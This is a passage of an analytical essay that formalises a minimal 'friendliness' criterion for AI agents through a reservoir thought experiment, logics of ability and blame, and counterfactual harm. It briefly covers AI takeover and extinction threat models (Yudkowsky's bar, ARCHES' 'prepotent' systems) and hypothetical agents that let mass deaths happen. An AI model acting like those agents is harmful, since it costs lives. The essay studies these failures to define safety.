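Self-driving cars pose a similar problem, since a car sometimes can't obey all its rules at once. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) looks for a route that satisfies the most important parts of a specification when no route satisfies the whole. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attaches a penalty to breaking each rule and minimises the penalties. In its example, the rules are to avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles and stay in the correct lane.

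*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) puts the rules in a strict order of priority. The planner compares two routes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie. In the paper's example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, so the car must leave its lane to get past. The planner ranks a route that hits something last. One collision-free route makes the most progress but never returns to the lane, and the planner ranks it below a route that makes similar progress and does return.

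Such an ordering works in the reservoir case only if the top rule measures how badly the agent breaks it. Suppose the top rule is a yes-or-no test, "no mass harm", and the next rule is "save water". In B, both options break the top rule, so they tie, and the second rule favours Hoarder. Halder and colleagues make the general point that yes-or-no logic suits planning poorly, because the planner needs to know how large a violation is. If the top rule counts deaths, 2 million deaths ranks above 3 million, and the water rule doesn't affect the choice.

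The criterion also needs the right measure of harm. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) defines a "level of unsafety", roughly how much of a route one would have to delete for the rest to obey the rule, weighted by the rule's priority. That suits a car that strays out of its lane for a few seconds. Applied to floods, it could rate a sudden one that kills 3 million as less unsafe than a slow one that kills 2 million, because the sudden one is over sooner.

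The simplest repair for B therefore counts deaths directly. Let D(π, s) be the largest number of deaths in any outcome that can follow when π acts from s. The least-harm variant is:

F(π, s) ⇔ D(π, s) ≤ D(π′, s) for every policy π′ available in s

Careful passes in B and Hoarder fails. But a single avoidable death is enough to fail an agent, as in the utilitarian test that Krarup and colleagues formalised, so the criterion is hardly minimal any more.

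One could apply the least-harm variant only where mass harm is unavoidable and keep the original formula everywhere else. But the standard would then be stricter where mass harm is unavoidable. An agent in W, where everyone could be saved, could let 999,999 people die without failing, while an agent in B, where at least 2,000,000 people must die, would fail if one more died.

A more even repair compares the deaths with the fewest that the agent could have achieved:

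F(π, s) ⇔ D(π, s) − (the smallest D of any policy available in s) < 1,000,000

Careful's excess in B is zero. Hoarder's is exactly 1 million, so it fails. Delayer and Bystander still fail in Q and W, with an excess of 2 million each. But this formula is less strict than the original in some situations. If the best available policy would result in 500,000 deaths, mass harm is avoidable and the original criterion allows at most 999,999 deaths, while the new one allows 1,499,999. Requiring an agent to satisfy both formulas restores the original limit, and Hoarder still fails.

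### Where to draw the line

The threshold of 1 million is arbitrary, and in W an agent that lets 999,999 people die passes the original criterion, just like one that saves everyone. Any sharp threshold has this effect. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of deaths the criterion permits, but also brings the criterion closer to forbidding every accident.

The definition must also specify which deaths count. Almost all of the valley's 3 million residents will die within about a century. If H included those deaths, mass harm would be unavoidable in every situation and every agent would pass vacuously. Counting each year's deaths separately solves this problem, but it permits 999,999 deaths a year for three years, which would kill all but three of the original residents. Counting only premature deaths is more sensible, though it requires a baseline for how long people would otherwise have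 lived.

Yudkowsky set a far lower bar in 2022. He would accept a powerful AI that had less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than one billion people while carrying out a "pivotal" engineering task, meaning one big enough to stop anybody else from building a machine that destroys the world. Because the AI must complete a useful task, an inert object such as a sponge doesn't meet this bar. He chose it to argue that current techniques would fail even a low standard, not to describe a friendly machine. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in achieving anything better than the near-certain death of everyone, and he expected that getting the risk below 5 per cent would then take only slightly more effort.

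A different threshold came up in an online discussion about whether anyone could prove AI alignment impossible. One participant thought a definition precise enough for such a proof would be very hard to find. Another answered that a minimal definition would be easier. The proposal concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and act across many domains. An AGI would count as aligned if its continued existence does not eventually change the world's conditions beyond the ranges in which existing humans could survive.

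The sceptic replied that this was an English sentence with no apparent connection to mathematical objects. Defenders said that "exist", "change" and "learn" can all be formally defined, and that a rigorous definition must also state how its symbols correspond to the physical world. That second requirement is fair, but saying that these words can be formalised does not provide a formula.

Other objections concerned the proposal's content. An AGI could do its damage within a year and then cease to exist, so its *continued* existence is the wrong thing to test. The word "eventually" sets no time limit, and a future in which the Earth becomes uninhabitable after a trillion years might be very good. People might also adapt to conditions that would kill them today. The proposal's defender conceded that it left out short-term disasters, such as a nuclear war triggered by an AGI, and explained that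 the extinction in question would come within about 500 years. The defender rejected the objection about adaptation, arguing that machines and human bodies need conditions too different for people to adapt.

With these corrections, the proposal might become:

for every time t from deployment until T: the conditions at t are within R

Here R is the range of survivable conditions and T is, for example, 500 years after deployment. The formula still applies until T if the machine ceases to exist, which answers the first objection. However, a machine could kill everyone one by one without changing the air, water or temperature, and the formula would still be true at every moment.

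Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, also use human survival as the criterion. They call an AI system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of humans could stop. They count such a system as misaligned if it is "unsurvivable", meaning that deploying it would create conditions that the human species can't survive. They chose extinction rather than catastrophes in general because it is relatively concrete and almost everyone agrees that it matters.

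This line permits enormous harm. A system that kills everyone except a viable population passes. So do Delayer, Bystander and Hoarder, since none of the reservoir's outcomes threatens the species. Critch and Krueger also mention that if humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does, its habitat was never unsurvivable, and their definition doesn't count the AI that led it there as misaligned. They leave "bring about" undefined, so if one system builds another that makes the Earth uninhabitable, it is unclear whether the first brought this about.

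Even so, the standard may be hard to meet. Critch and Krueger argue that humans need specific levels of oxygen, water, temperature, air pressure and radiation, and that most possible future states of the Earth lack at least one of these. A system that transformed the planet without regard for people would probably leave it in such a state.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considered and rejected a definition of solving the alignment problem that set the bar about as low as Yudkowsky's. It would cover only safe access to one narrow capability, which people would then have to use to make the world safer, and he wanted to describe the whole problem. He counts the problem as solved only if people avoid a hostile AI takeover, build superintelligent agents, and get the main benefits of superintelligence, at least partly from those agents. He also rejected the opposite extreme, which would require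 an AI to which we would happily hand unlimited power. His reasons concern when a research problem is finished, so they don't count against using a minimum to disqualify agents, but they are a good reason not to mistake the minimum for the goal.

Instead of counting deaths, one can measure how much of what people value an agent destroys. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, begin with the value V₀ that the world would have for the designer if nobody deployed the agent. Anything below V₀ is detrimental, but a robot that knocks over a vase is also detrimental and hardly catastrophic. They therefore add a second reference point, V₁, which is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if:

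V ≤ η · V₁ + (1 − η) · V₀

They illustrate V₁ with a player of the computer game Minecraft who has spent a long time building a city. Events unrelated to the player's wishes might fill the world with random blocks or with nothing but air. Losing the city this way would be catastrophic, but a malicious agent could do worse by building the city that the player most detests, perhaps one in which every building looks like a giant spider.

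In a simpler example, people gradually move towards a desirable square on a grid, and V₀ is about 7.8 while V₁ is zero. With η = 0.5 the threshold is 3.9, so an agent that reduces the value to 4 destroys almost half of it but is not catastrophic at that η. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) leaves the choice of threshold even more open. The upper reference point is the best that a policy can achieve without any information about the world or the designer's wishes, as when an untrained robot falls over and lies there. The lower one is the result when a highly capable agent pursues a goal unrelated to those wishes. The designer may place the safety threshold almost anywhere between them.

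The verdict on Bystander in W changes if the result is compared with a world that has no agent. If nobody else would sound the alarm, 2 million people die in that world too, so Bystander's silence makes no difference and its performance is not even detrimental. Bystander still fails the minimal criterion because it could have prevented the deaths.

### Allowing for chance

In practice, hardly any policy rules out mass harm, so a usable criterion probably has to tolerate some risk. A natural version replaces "no outcome is in H" with a limit ε on the probability of mass harm, and requires an agent to stay within the limit whenever some available policy does. If ε is 1 per cent, this criterion permits an agent to run a 1 per cent risk of drowning all 3 million residents just to save an hour's work.

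Yudkowsky's bar combines a deaths threshold with a probability limit, which can give strange results. An AI with a 49 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people meets his limit, although the expected number of deaths is about 3.9 billion. An AI with a 51 per cent chance of killing 1.1 billion exceeds it, with about 560 million expected deaths. The bar is still useful as a rough indication of how far away safety is, but it is unsuitable for choosing between two AIs.

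Small risks also add up. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore judge an agent by its whole run. At each step t, the agent has some chance μₜ of avoiding catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Its overall chance is the product:

μ₁ · μ₂ · … · μ_T

An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

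Plaut and colleagues use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error, so their method does not depend on the number of deaths. They compare the agent with a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI doctor, and define the agent's *regret* as the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The mentor serves roughly the same purpose as Avoidable(s). If the mentor would avoid catastrophe only 60 per cent of the time, an agent that does the same has no regret. However, an agent with no regret may also repeat all of the mentor's mistakes.

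An agent can meet this standard only under certain assumptions. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in general, an agent that rarely asks the mentor for help is almost guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided it. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic, and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones, an algorithm exists whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the run gets longer.

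A fixed limit ε causes a problem similar to the one with B. Suppose the sirens in W are unreliable, so that sounding the alarm saves the valley 98 per cent of the time and staying silent never saves it. No policy keeps the risk below 1 per cent, so the condition is false and Bystander passes vacuously.

A formula in *Towards Responsible AI* avoids this by placing a policy on a scale between the worst and the best that the agent could do:

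(P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P_π is the probability that π avoids the bad states, and P_min and P_max are the lowest and highest such probabilities among the available policies. The thesis uses the ratio to measure whether an agent intends to avoid those states, but the ratio can also measure the agent's conduct. With the unreliable sirens, silence scores 0 and sounding the alarm scores 1. A friendly agent might have to score at least 0.95, which here means at least a 93.1 per cent chance of saving the valley.

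The denominator is how much the agent can change the probability of mass harm. When it is tiny, the ratio exaggerates small shortfalls, so an agent can score 0 for accepting a 98.0 per cent chance of safety instead of 98.1 per cent. In B the denominator is zero because no policy changes that probability, so the ratio is undefined, and Careful and Hoarder can be distinguished only by counting deaths.

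## When harm counts as avoidable

The minimal criterion constrains an agent only where mass harm is avoidable, so the definition of "avoidable" determines which agents it excuses. The word has at least three reasonable meanings. In the formulas below, σ is a strategy the agent could follow from s onwards, b is everything that other people, machines and chance do, and out(s, σ, b) is the resulting outcome. ∃ means "there exists", ∀ means "for every", and ∉ means "is not in".

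On the *hindsight* reading, some strategy would have worked given b\*, which is what everyone else in fact did:

∃σ: out(s, σ, b\*) ∉ H

On the *guarantee* reading, some strategy works whatever others do:

∃σ ∀b: out(s, σ, b) ∉ H

On the *know-how* reading, one strategy works in every situation s′ that the agent cannot tell apart from s, which logicians write as s′ ~ s:

∃σ ∀s′ ~ s ∀b: out(s′, σ, b) ∉ H

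These formulas are reconstructions, though logicians have studied closely related formulas for all three. Each is stricter than the one before it, because a strategy that works in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from s also works in s, and a strategy that works whatever others do also works given what they actually did.

The order of the quantifiers matters. "For every b there exists a σ" means that the agent has an answer to anything others might do, but it may need to know what they will do before it can pick the answer. "There exists a σ such that for every b" is stronger because it requires a single σ that works whatever others do.

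### Guarantees against whatever others do

Suppose that in situation N, the agent and the operator of a neighbouring dam must each release water at the same moment, through either the east or the west channel. Each channel can carry only one release, so if both choose the same one, it overflows and 2 million people die. Whatever the neighbour does, one of the agent's options would have kept everyone safe, so mass harm is avoidable on the hindsight reading. It is unavoidable on the guarantee reading, because neither channel is safe against both of the neighbour's choices.

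Under the hindsight reading, every policy fails the minimal criterion in N. The reading makes the condition true there, so the criterion requires that no possible outcome of the agent's conduct contain mass harm, which no policy can achieve. The guarantee reading avoids this problem because it makes the condition true only when some strategy could meet the requirement.

Hindsight also misleads when others would have reacted to a different choice. In *Blameworthiness in Security Games* (2019), an attacker knows the defender's strategy. Suppose the defender guards the east gate and the attacker strikes the west one. Guarding the west gate might not have prevented an attack, because the attacker would have known and could have struck the east gate instead.

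Computer scientists have a language for the guarantee reading. Older temporal logics, which describe how systems change over time, could state that something holds in every possible future or in at least one. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, added statements about what particular players can bring about. In their model, every player picks a move in each state, and the moves together determine the next state. A strategy specifies a move for every possible history. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in a state if the players in group A have strategies that make ψ true in every course of events those strategies allow. The guarantee reading then becomes:

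⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ □ ¬(mass harm)

Here □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". The test is like a game in which, each round, a protagonist picks A's moves and then an antagonist picks everyone else's.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the logic with a railway crossing. The gate controller can keep a train out by withholding permission, but it can get the train in only if the train cooperates. Alur and colleagues also give an abstract game with the same structure as N, in which player 1 cannot *enforce* a result and player 2 cannot *avoid* it. This gap disappears when the players take turns and see each other's moves. If the neighbour releases water first and the agent can see which channel it takes, the agent can use the other one.

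The guarantee reading depends heavily on which actions by others the model includes. In W, sounding the alarm saves everyone only on the assumption that the residents respond to it. If b includes a case in which a million of them stay in bed, no strategy guarantees safety, and Bystander's silence passes vacuously. If the model included every physically possible human action, almost any agent whose help requires cooperation would be excused.

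Physical restraints can also excuse an agent. *A Logic of Inability* (2026) describes several uses of the concept of inability. A person who cannot comply with a norm has no obligation to comply, and engineers can trust a containment system if the machine inside cannot get out. Both uses apply in W. If engineers lock an agent away from the alarm, it cannot misuse the alarm and therefore passes the minimal criterion, whatever it would have done with access.

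### Blame and preventing strategies

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, use the guarantee reading to define blame. For a group of agents C and a statement φ, which might be "2 million people died", their definition amounts to:

C is to blame for φ ⇔ φ is true, and C had a joint action that rules out φ whatever others do

The example comes from a 2018 case in California, in which a four-year-old accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin and the police arrested the victim's grandfather. In the model, the grandfather can either hide the gun or leave it exposed. The girl lives if he hides it, and may live or die if he leaves it exposed. He did nothing that forced her death, but he is to blame for it in the model because hiding the gun would have prevented it.

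In the model, blame also differs from failing the minimal criterion. If the grandfather leaves the gun exposed and nothing happens, there is no death to blame him for. He would still fail the minimal criterion if it were applied to a single death instead of a million, because his conduct could have led to a death and he could have ruled that out. The criterion is therefore the better test of an agent before deployment, since an agent can fail it without having caused any harm.

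Naumov and Tao prove that their definition obeys a rule they call Fairness, under which a group that is to blame for φ in one course of events is to blame whenever φ happens. Precautions that don't guarantee φ is avoided therefore make no difference to blame when it happens. If the grandfather could have locked up the gun but put it on a high shelf, and the child reached it anyway, the grandfather would be as much to blame as if he had left it on the table.

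*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) similarly takes "could have done otherwise" to mean that the agent had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the harm, whatever others did. In its example, one author's uncle braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a lorry. If driving on would have avoided the collision whatever the lorry driver did, this definition makes the uncle responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. The definition therefore identifies who could have prevented the harm, and a further test would be needed to establish fault.

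*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) applies the idea to decisions made in several steps. An agent is responsible if it had a preventing strategy at some point in the process. Under this definition, Delayer is responsible for the deaths in B because it could have repaired the dam in Q, even though its conduct in B passes vacuously.

Whether an agent had a preventing strategy also depends on how the harm is described. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026), three factories can dump pollutants into lakes. One factory can save the fish in Lake B by dumping into Lake A, so it is responsible if the harm is the death of the fish in Lake B. But no factory can guarantee that the fish survive in all three lakes, so none is responsible if the harm is the death of fish in any of them. Hoarder, which keeps the gates shut in B, is a similar case. Some mass harm is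 unavoidable there, but opening the gates would save a particular million people, so Hoarder would fail if the criterion named those people.

### Frankfurt's counterexamples

Definitions of this kind rest on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done otherwise. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that the principle is false. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain act but will force him to do it only if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

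The same problem arises at the reservoir. Let W\* be like W, except that a hidden device will cut the siren's cable if the agent reaches for the alarm. Bystander stays silent, the device does nothing, and 2 million people die. The guarantee reading makes the harm unavoidable, so Bystander passes vacuously, although it acts as it does in W and for the same reasons. The hindsight reading makes the harm avoidable, because it holds fixed the fact that the device did nothing. Holding actual behavior fixed in this way also misled us about the attacker at the gates.

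Some philosophers defend the principle by arguing that Jones had an alternative, since he could have begun to decide differently and triggered Black's intervention. John Martin Fischer called such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argued that they are too slight to explain why Jones is responsible. In W\*, the corresponding alternative is to reach for the alarm, which saves nobody.

Peter van Inwagen replied that Jones is responsible for a particular event, his own act, which would have been a different event if Black had caused it. In the reservoir case, Bystander could have avoided "2 million people die while the agent does nothing", but not "2 million people die". Using this reply in the minimal criterion would require adding the agent's conduct to the definition of mass harm, which is about deaths.

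Others, including David Widerker and Robert Kane, ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign fully determines the decision, Frankfurt has assumed determinism, and anyone who thinks determinism rules out responsibility will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign is unreliable, Jones could still have decided differently. Alfred Mele and David Robb answered with a case that needs no sign, in which a process in the brain will produce the decision at a set moment unless the person independently makes it at that moment. The objection is weaker for a dam controller, because one can predict what a deterministic program will do by running a copy of it, and a definition of friendliness needn't assume that the program has free will.

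Frankfurt suggested a narrower principle, under which inability excuses people only if they acted as they did *because* they could not have done otherwise. This gives the right result for Bystander, which did not know about the device. But applying the principle requires knowing why the agent acted, and the minimal criterion does not.

The counterexample is a smaller problem for a definition of friendliness than for a theory of blame, which must be right about W\* in isolation. To count as friendly, an agent must also pass in W, where there is no device, and Bystander fails there on the guarantee reading.

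### One strategy for situations that look the same

L1 and L2 look the same to the agent, but opening the gates is safe only in L1 and shutting them only in L2. On the hindsight and guarantee readings, mass harm is avoidable in each situation. But a deterministic policy must do the same thing in both:

| Policy | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Open the gates | passes | fails |
| Shut the gates | fails | passes |

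An agent can meet the criterion in either situation taken separately, but no deterministic policy meets it in both, because the agent can't tell which situation it is in. If the domain includes both, no deterministic policy can be friendly in every situation.

On the know-how reading, mass harm is avoidable in neither L1 nor L2, because no single strategy works in both. Every policy therefore passes vacuously. The agent knows that each situation has an option that would save the valley, but it does not know which option that is in the situation it faces. Formally, "for every s′ there exists a σ that avoids mass harm in s′" is true, but "there exists a σ that avoids mass harm in every s′" is false.

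Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, defend this reading with a traffic example that has the same structure. A truck's brakes fail as it approaches a junction. The driver of a car can avoid it by either speeding up or slowing down, but which one works depends on the truck's speed, which she does not know. She slows down, and they collide. She had a strategy that would have prevented the collision, but Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible. They therefore require a strategy that works in every starting state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. A self-driving car that receives the truck's exact speed by radio can tell the states apart, so it is to blame if it slows down when it should have sped up.

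Their definition counts harm as avoidable only if the agent knew how to prevent it, but the agent doesn't need to know that the harm happened. For example, a murderer is to blame for a death even if he never learns that the victim died.

Restricting the agent to rules that treat identical readings identically isn't enough. *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls these rules *uniform* strategies and separates weak from strong uniformity. "Always open the gates" is uniform and works from L1, so harm in L1 is avoidable in the weak sense. The strong sense, like the know-how reading, also requires the same strategy to succeed from L2.

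A strategy may include finding things out. If the agent has time to send an engineer to inspect the gates, then "inspect the gates and act on the findings" works in both L1 and L2. Mass harm is then avoidable on the know-how reading, and an agent that guesses without inspecting fails, even if it guesses correctly.

However, the know-how reading can be far too lenient, because a single situation where no strategy works, if the agent can't rule it out, excuses silence even where the alarm works. Suppose the agent in W can't rule out the hidden device in W\*. No strategy works in W\*, so no strategy works in every situation the agent can't tell apart from W. The harm in W therefore counts as unavoidable, and Bystander passes there too.

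### Ought and ability

The logician John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) offers a solution. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Earlier systems took "you ought to do it" to mean, roughly, that you do it in all the best possible worlds. Bartha's (2002) review of the book describes Horty's counterexample, in which you can bet 5 dollars on a coin toss, double or nothing. In the best possible world you bet and end up with 10 dollars, so the older analysis implies that you ought to bet, whatever the odds, though few people think anyone is obligated to gamble.

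Horty's solution uses *dominance*, where one action dominates another if its result is at least as good in all circumstances and better in some. An agent ought to ensure p if every available action that does not guarantee p is dominated by one that does. Keeping the 5 dollars is better than betting if the coin would have landed badly, so betting does not dominate keeping the money, and the agent has no obligation to bet.

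Horty builds on "stit" logic, short for "seeing to it that". The formula [i]φ means that agent i sees to it that φ, and ◇[i]φ means that i has an available choice that would guarantee φ. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon, 2026) compares ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". They note that traditional deontic stit logic implies the version requiring ability, in which ◇[i]φ is true if i ought to bring about φ. When φ is "no mass harm", ◇[i]φ is the guarantee reading.

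Van Berkel and Lyon point out that this version still permits obligations that an agent cannot help fulfilling, such as an obligation to make a tautology true. Two stronger versions rule these out. "Refrainability" requires that the agent could also have refrained from guaranteeing the result. Adding it to the definition of "avoidable" changes none of the minimal criterion's verdicts, because where the agent can't refrain, every option is safe and every policy already passes. "Control", the stronger condition, requires that the agent could have guaranteed the opposite. Adding it would excuse the grandfather, since leaving the gun exposed made a death possible without guaranteeing it.

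Logicians have also added knowledge to stit logic. As *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains, Jan Broersen proposed writing ability with knowledge as ◇Kᵢ[i]φ, where Kᵢ means "i knows that". Horty and Eric Pacuit instead use *types* of action that the agent knows to guarantee φ. "Opening the gates" is one type, although it has different results in L1 and L2.

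One of Horty's puzzles about knowledge closely resembles L1 and L2. In the version presented in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (2019), a gambler knows that it ought to win but cannot tell from this which bet to place. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, address such puzzles by separating objective from subjective oughts and ranking the actions an agent can knowingly perform. At the reservoir, the agent objectively ought to open the gates in L1, but it has no subjective obligation to choose either option.

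Dominance also solves the problem with the hidden device. Let Z(π, s) be the set of situations, among those the agent cannot tell apart from s, in which π avoids mass harm whatever others do. A criterion adapted from Horty is:

F(π, s) ⇔ no available policy π′ avoids mass harm in all of Z(π, s) and in at least one further situation that looks the same as s

Sounding the alarm works in W and silence works in neither W nor W\*, so Bystander fails in both situations. The verdict in W\* agrees with Frankfurt's judgement about Jones. In L1 and L2, opening and shutting each work in one situation, so neither dominates and both pass. This definition seems to me the best of the yes-or-no ones, because it excuses honest ignorance without excusing an agent that doesn't try.

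### Letting the agent toss a coin

Neither dominance nor the know-how reading takes account of probability. If the gauge readings almost always mean L1 and very rarely L2, both still allow the agent to shut the gates.

Suppose the agent may randomise, and let p be the probability that it opens the gates. It avoids mass harm with probability p in L1 and 1 − p in L2. The lower of the two is its guaranteed chance of avoiding mass harm, which is highest when p is one half. Tossing a fair coin therefore gives the agent a 50 per cent chance in both situations, whereas each deterministic policy is certain to lead to mass harm in one of them. The coin also works in N, as long as the neighbour can't see how it lands.

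To state the criterion with probabilities, let g(π, s) be the lowest probability with which π avoids mass harm, across everything others might do and every situation the agent cannot tell apart from s. Let v(s) be the highest value of g that any available policy achieves. Then:

F(π, s) ⇔ g(π, s) ≥ v(s) − ε

The number ε is the shortfall we tolerate. In L1 and L2, v is 0.5. With ε = 0.05, an agent passes if it opens the gates with probability between 45 and 55 per cent, and both deterministic policies fail. A fixed risk limit below 50 per cent would instead excuse every policy, as with the unreliable sirens.

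Guarding against the worst case can make harm more likely overall. If the readings mean L1 nine times out of ten, always opening the gates saves the valley 90 per cent of the time, while tossing the coin saves it only 50 per cent of the time. The formula still requires something close to the coin toss. It also fails in the case of the hidden device. If the agent can't rule out W\*, every policy's guaranteed chance is zero, so staying silent satisfies the formula.

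Averaging over the situations solves both problems if the agent has reliable probabilities for them:

F(π, s) ⇔ average chance that π avoids mass harm ≥ highest average of any available policy − ε

If the device is present in 1 per cent of cases, sounding the alarm scores 0.99 and staying silent scores 0. If L1 and L2 are equally likely, every policy scores 0.5, so flipping the coin is no better than a fixed choice. The worst-case version is better suited to situations where an opponent chooses between L1 and L2 or nobody knows the odds.

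A graded measure of responsibility could replace the pass mark. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) assigns degrees of responsibility based on how the outcome would have changed if an agent had acted differently. It also studies agents that weigh their expected rewards against the responsibility they may incur. Such agents may accept more responsibility for a large enough reward, so a friendliness criterion would still need to limit how much they can incur.

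### Strategies the agent cannot find

All of these definitions depend on whether a strategy exists, but an agent also has to find it. Alur and colleagues show that if every player sees the complete state, the time a computer needs to check whether a group of players has a winning strategy is proportional to the number of transitions in the model. But models grow quickly. A dam with 100 components that can each be on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, not counting the states of the valley.

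Partial information makes the problem harder. Alur and colleagues prove that the worst cases take exponential time for a single player that sees only part of the state, like the agent with its gauges. When several cooperating players each see different parts, the problem is undecidable, meaning no program can answer correctly in every case.

The know-how reading does not account for these limits. Suppose the alarm in W works only if the agent enters the smaller of the two prime factors of a 600-digit number shown on a panel. The agent can see the number, so the number and its factors are the same in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from W. Entering that smaller factor is a single strategy that works in all of them. The deaths therefore count as avoidable on the know-how reading, although nobody knows a practical way to factor numbers like this with ordinary computers.

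One might try to count harm as avoidable only if some *program* could prevent it on the agent's machine within the hour. This doesn't help, because one such program simply has the right code stored in it. It exists as a mathematical object even if no programmer could have written it on purpose. A better version requires one program to succeed for every number n that the panel might show:

∃ program ℓ ∀n ∀b: ℓ enters the code within the hour, and the outcome is not in H

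No known program for an ordinary computer does this, so the agent would probably be excused under the definition. But someone has to choose the range of panels. If the range contains only one number, the program with the stored code qualifies. If it contains a broken panel, no program qualifies, and the agent is excused even when its own panel works and shows an easy number. In practice, it may be better to name a comparison, as Plaut and colleagues do with their mentor, and count harm as avoidable if a competent human operator or the best existing program would have prevented it with the same information and time.

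## Harm the agent causes and harm it allows

Bystander fails the minimal criterion in W because it stays silent about a leak that others caused. Many people would judge those others more harshly than Bystander. A rival requirement reflects this by asking only that the agent not do mass harm itself:

F(π, s) ⇔ in no outcome of following π from s does the agent fatally harm 1 million or more people

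This formula is a reconstruction. It has no condition about avoidability, because an agent can presumably always refrain from doing harm. But it needs a definition of harm that determines which deaths to attribute to the agent. Most definitions compare the actual outcome with a baseline, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently or had been absent, and the choice of baseline can change whether a death is attributed to the agent.

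### Two treatments with the same survival rate

On the most widely accepted account in philosophy, an action harms a person if that person would have been better off overall without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the agent's action a with a default action ā. Let y be the actual outcome, y\* the outcome that ā would have produced, and U the value of an outcome to the person affected. Then:

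harm = expected value of max{0, U(y\*) − U(y)}, given a and y

Because of the maximum, a case counts as harm only if the person would otherwise have been better off. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. In the model, the other half are robust enough to recover without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the 40 per cent who are resistant to it, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the 20 per cent who are allergic to it. Robustness, resistance and allergy are independent, which gives the following rates.

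| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 80% | 1 − 0.2 = 80% |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated (harm) | 0% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Survive, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

Benefit minus harm is 30 percentage points for both treatments, which is the gain over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the treatments, although only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it. They subtract a penalty, λ times the harm, from the utility to make the agent prefer treatment 1. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

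Penalising harm is different from penalising risk. In another example, an AI assistant manages Alice's investment and can multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that is certain to add 10 dollars. An agent that penalises variance never chooses the trade, because it treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An agent with a large enough harm penalty does choose it, because the trade can't leave Alice worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

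Richens and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, if an agent's objective depends only on the context, its action and the outcome, then after some change in the environment the best policy for that objective does needless harm, even if the agent is retrained there. Harm is needless when another action would do less harm and be at least as good for the user. Such an objective therefore cannot meet a requirement to avoid needless harm in every situation.

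Nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) emphasise in *Counterfactual Harm* that even a perfect randomised trial can only bound this kind of harm. A trial of either treatment above would find 80 per cent survival with treatment and 50 per cent without it. These figures are compatible with any rate of harm from 0 to 20 per cent, so we need to know how the treatments work to tell them apart.

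### Choosing the baseline in W

If the default action in W is to stay silent, Bystander's silence harms nobody, because it is the default. If the default is to sound the alarm, the same silence harms 2 million people.

Richens and colleagues let whoever is asking the question choose the default. In one of their examples, a passer-by with no duty of care leaves a patient untreated. The natural default is no treatment, so the passer-by fails to benefit the patient but does no harm. A doctor who fails to give a treatment that clinical guidelines require does harm the patient, because the natural default is to give it. Bystander runs the reservoir and has an alarm, which makes it more like the doctor. But this reasoning relies on a prior judgement about the agent's duties, so we cannot use the definition of harm to work out what those duties are. Judgements of harm in medicine may also depend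 on duties, since *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) argues that "first, do no harm" may in practice mean giving the due standard of care.

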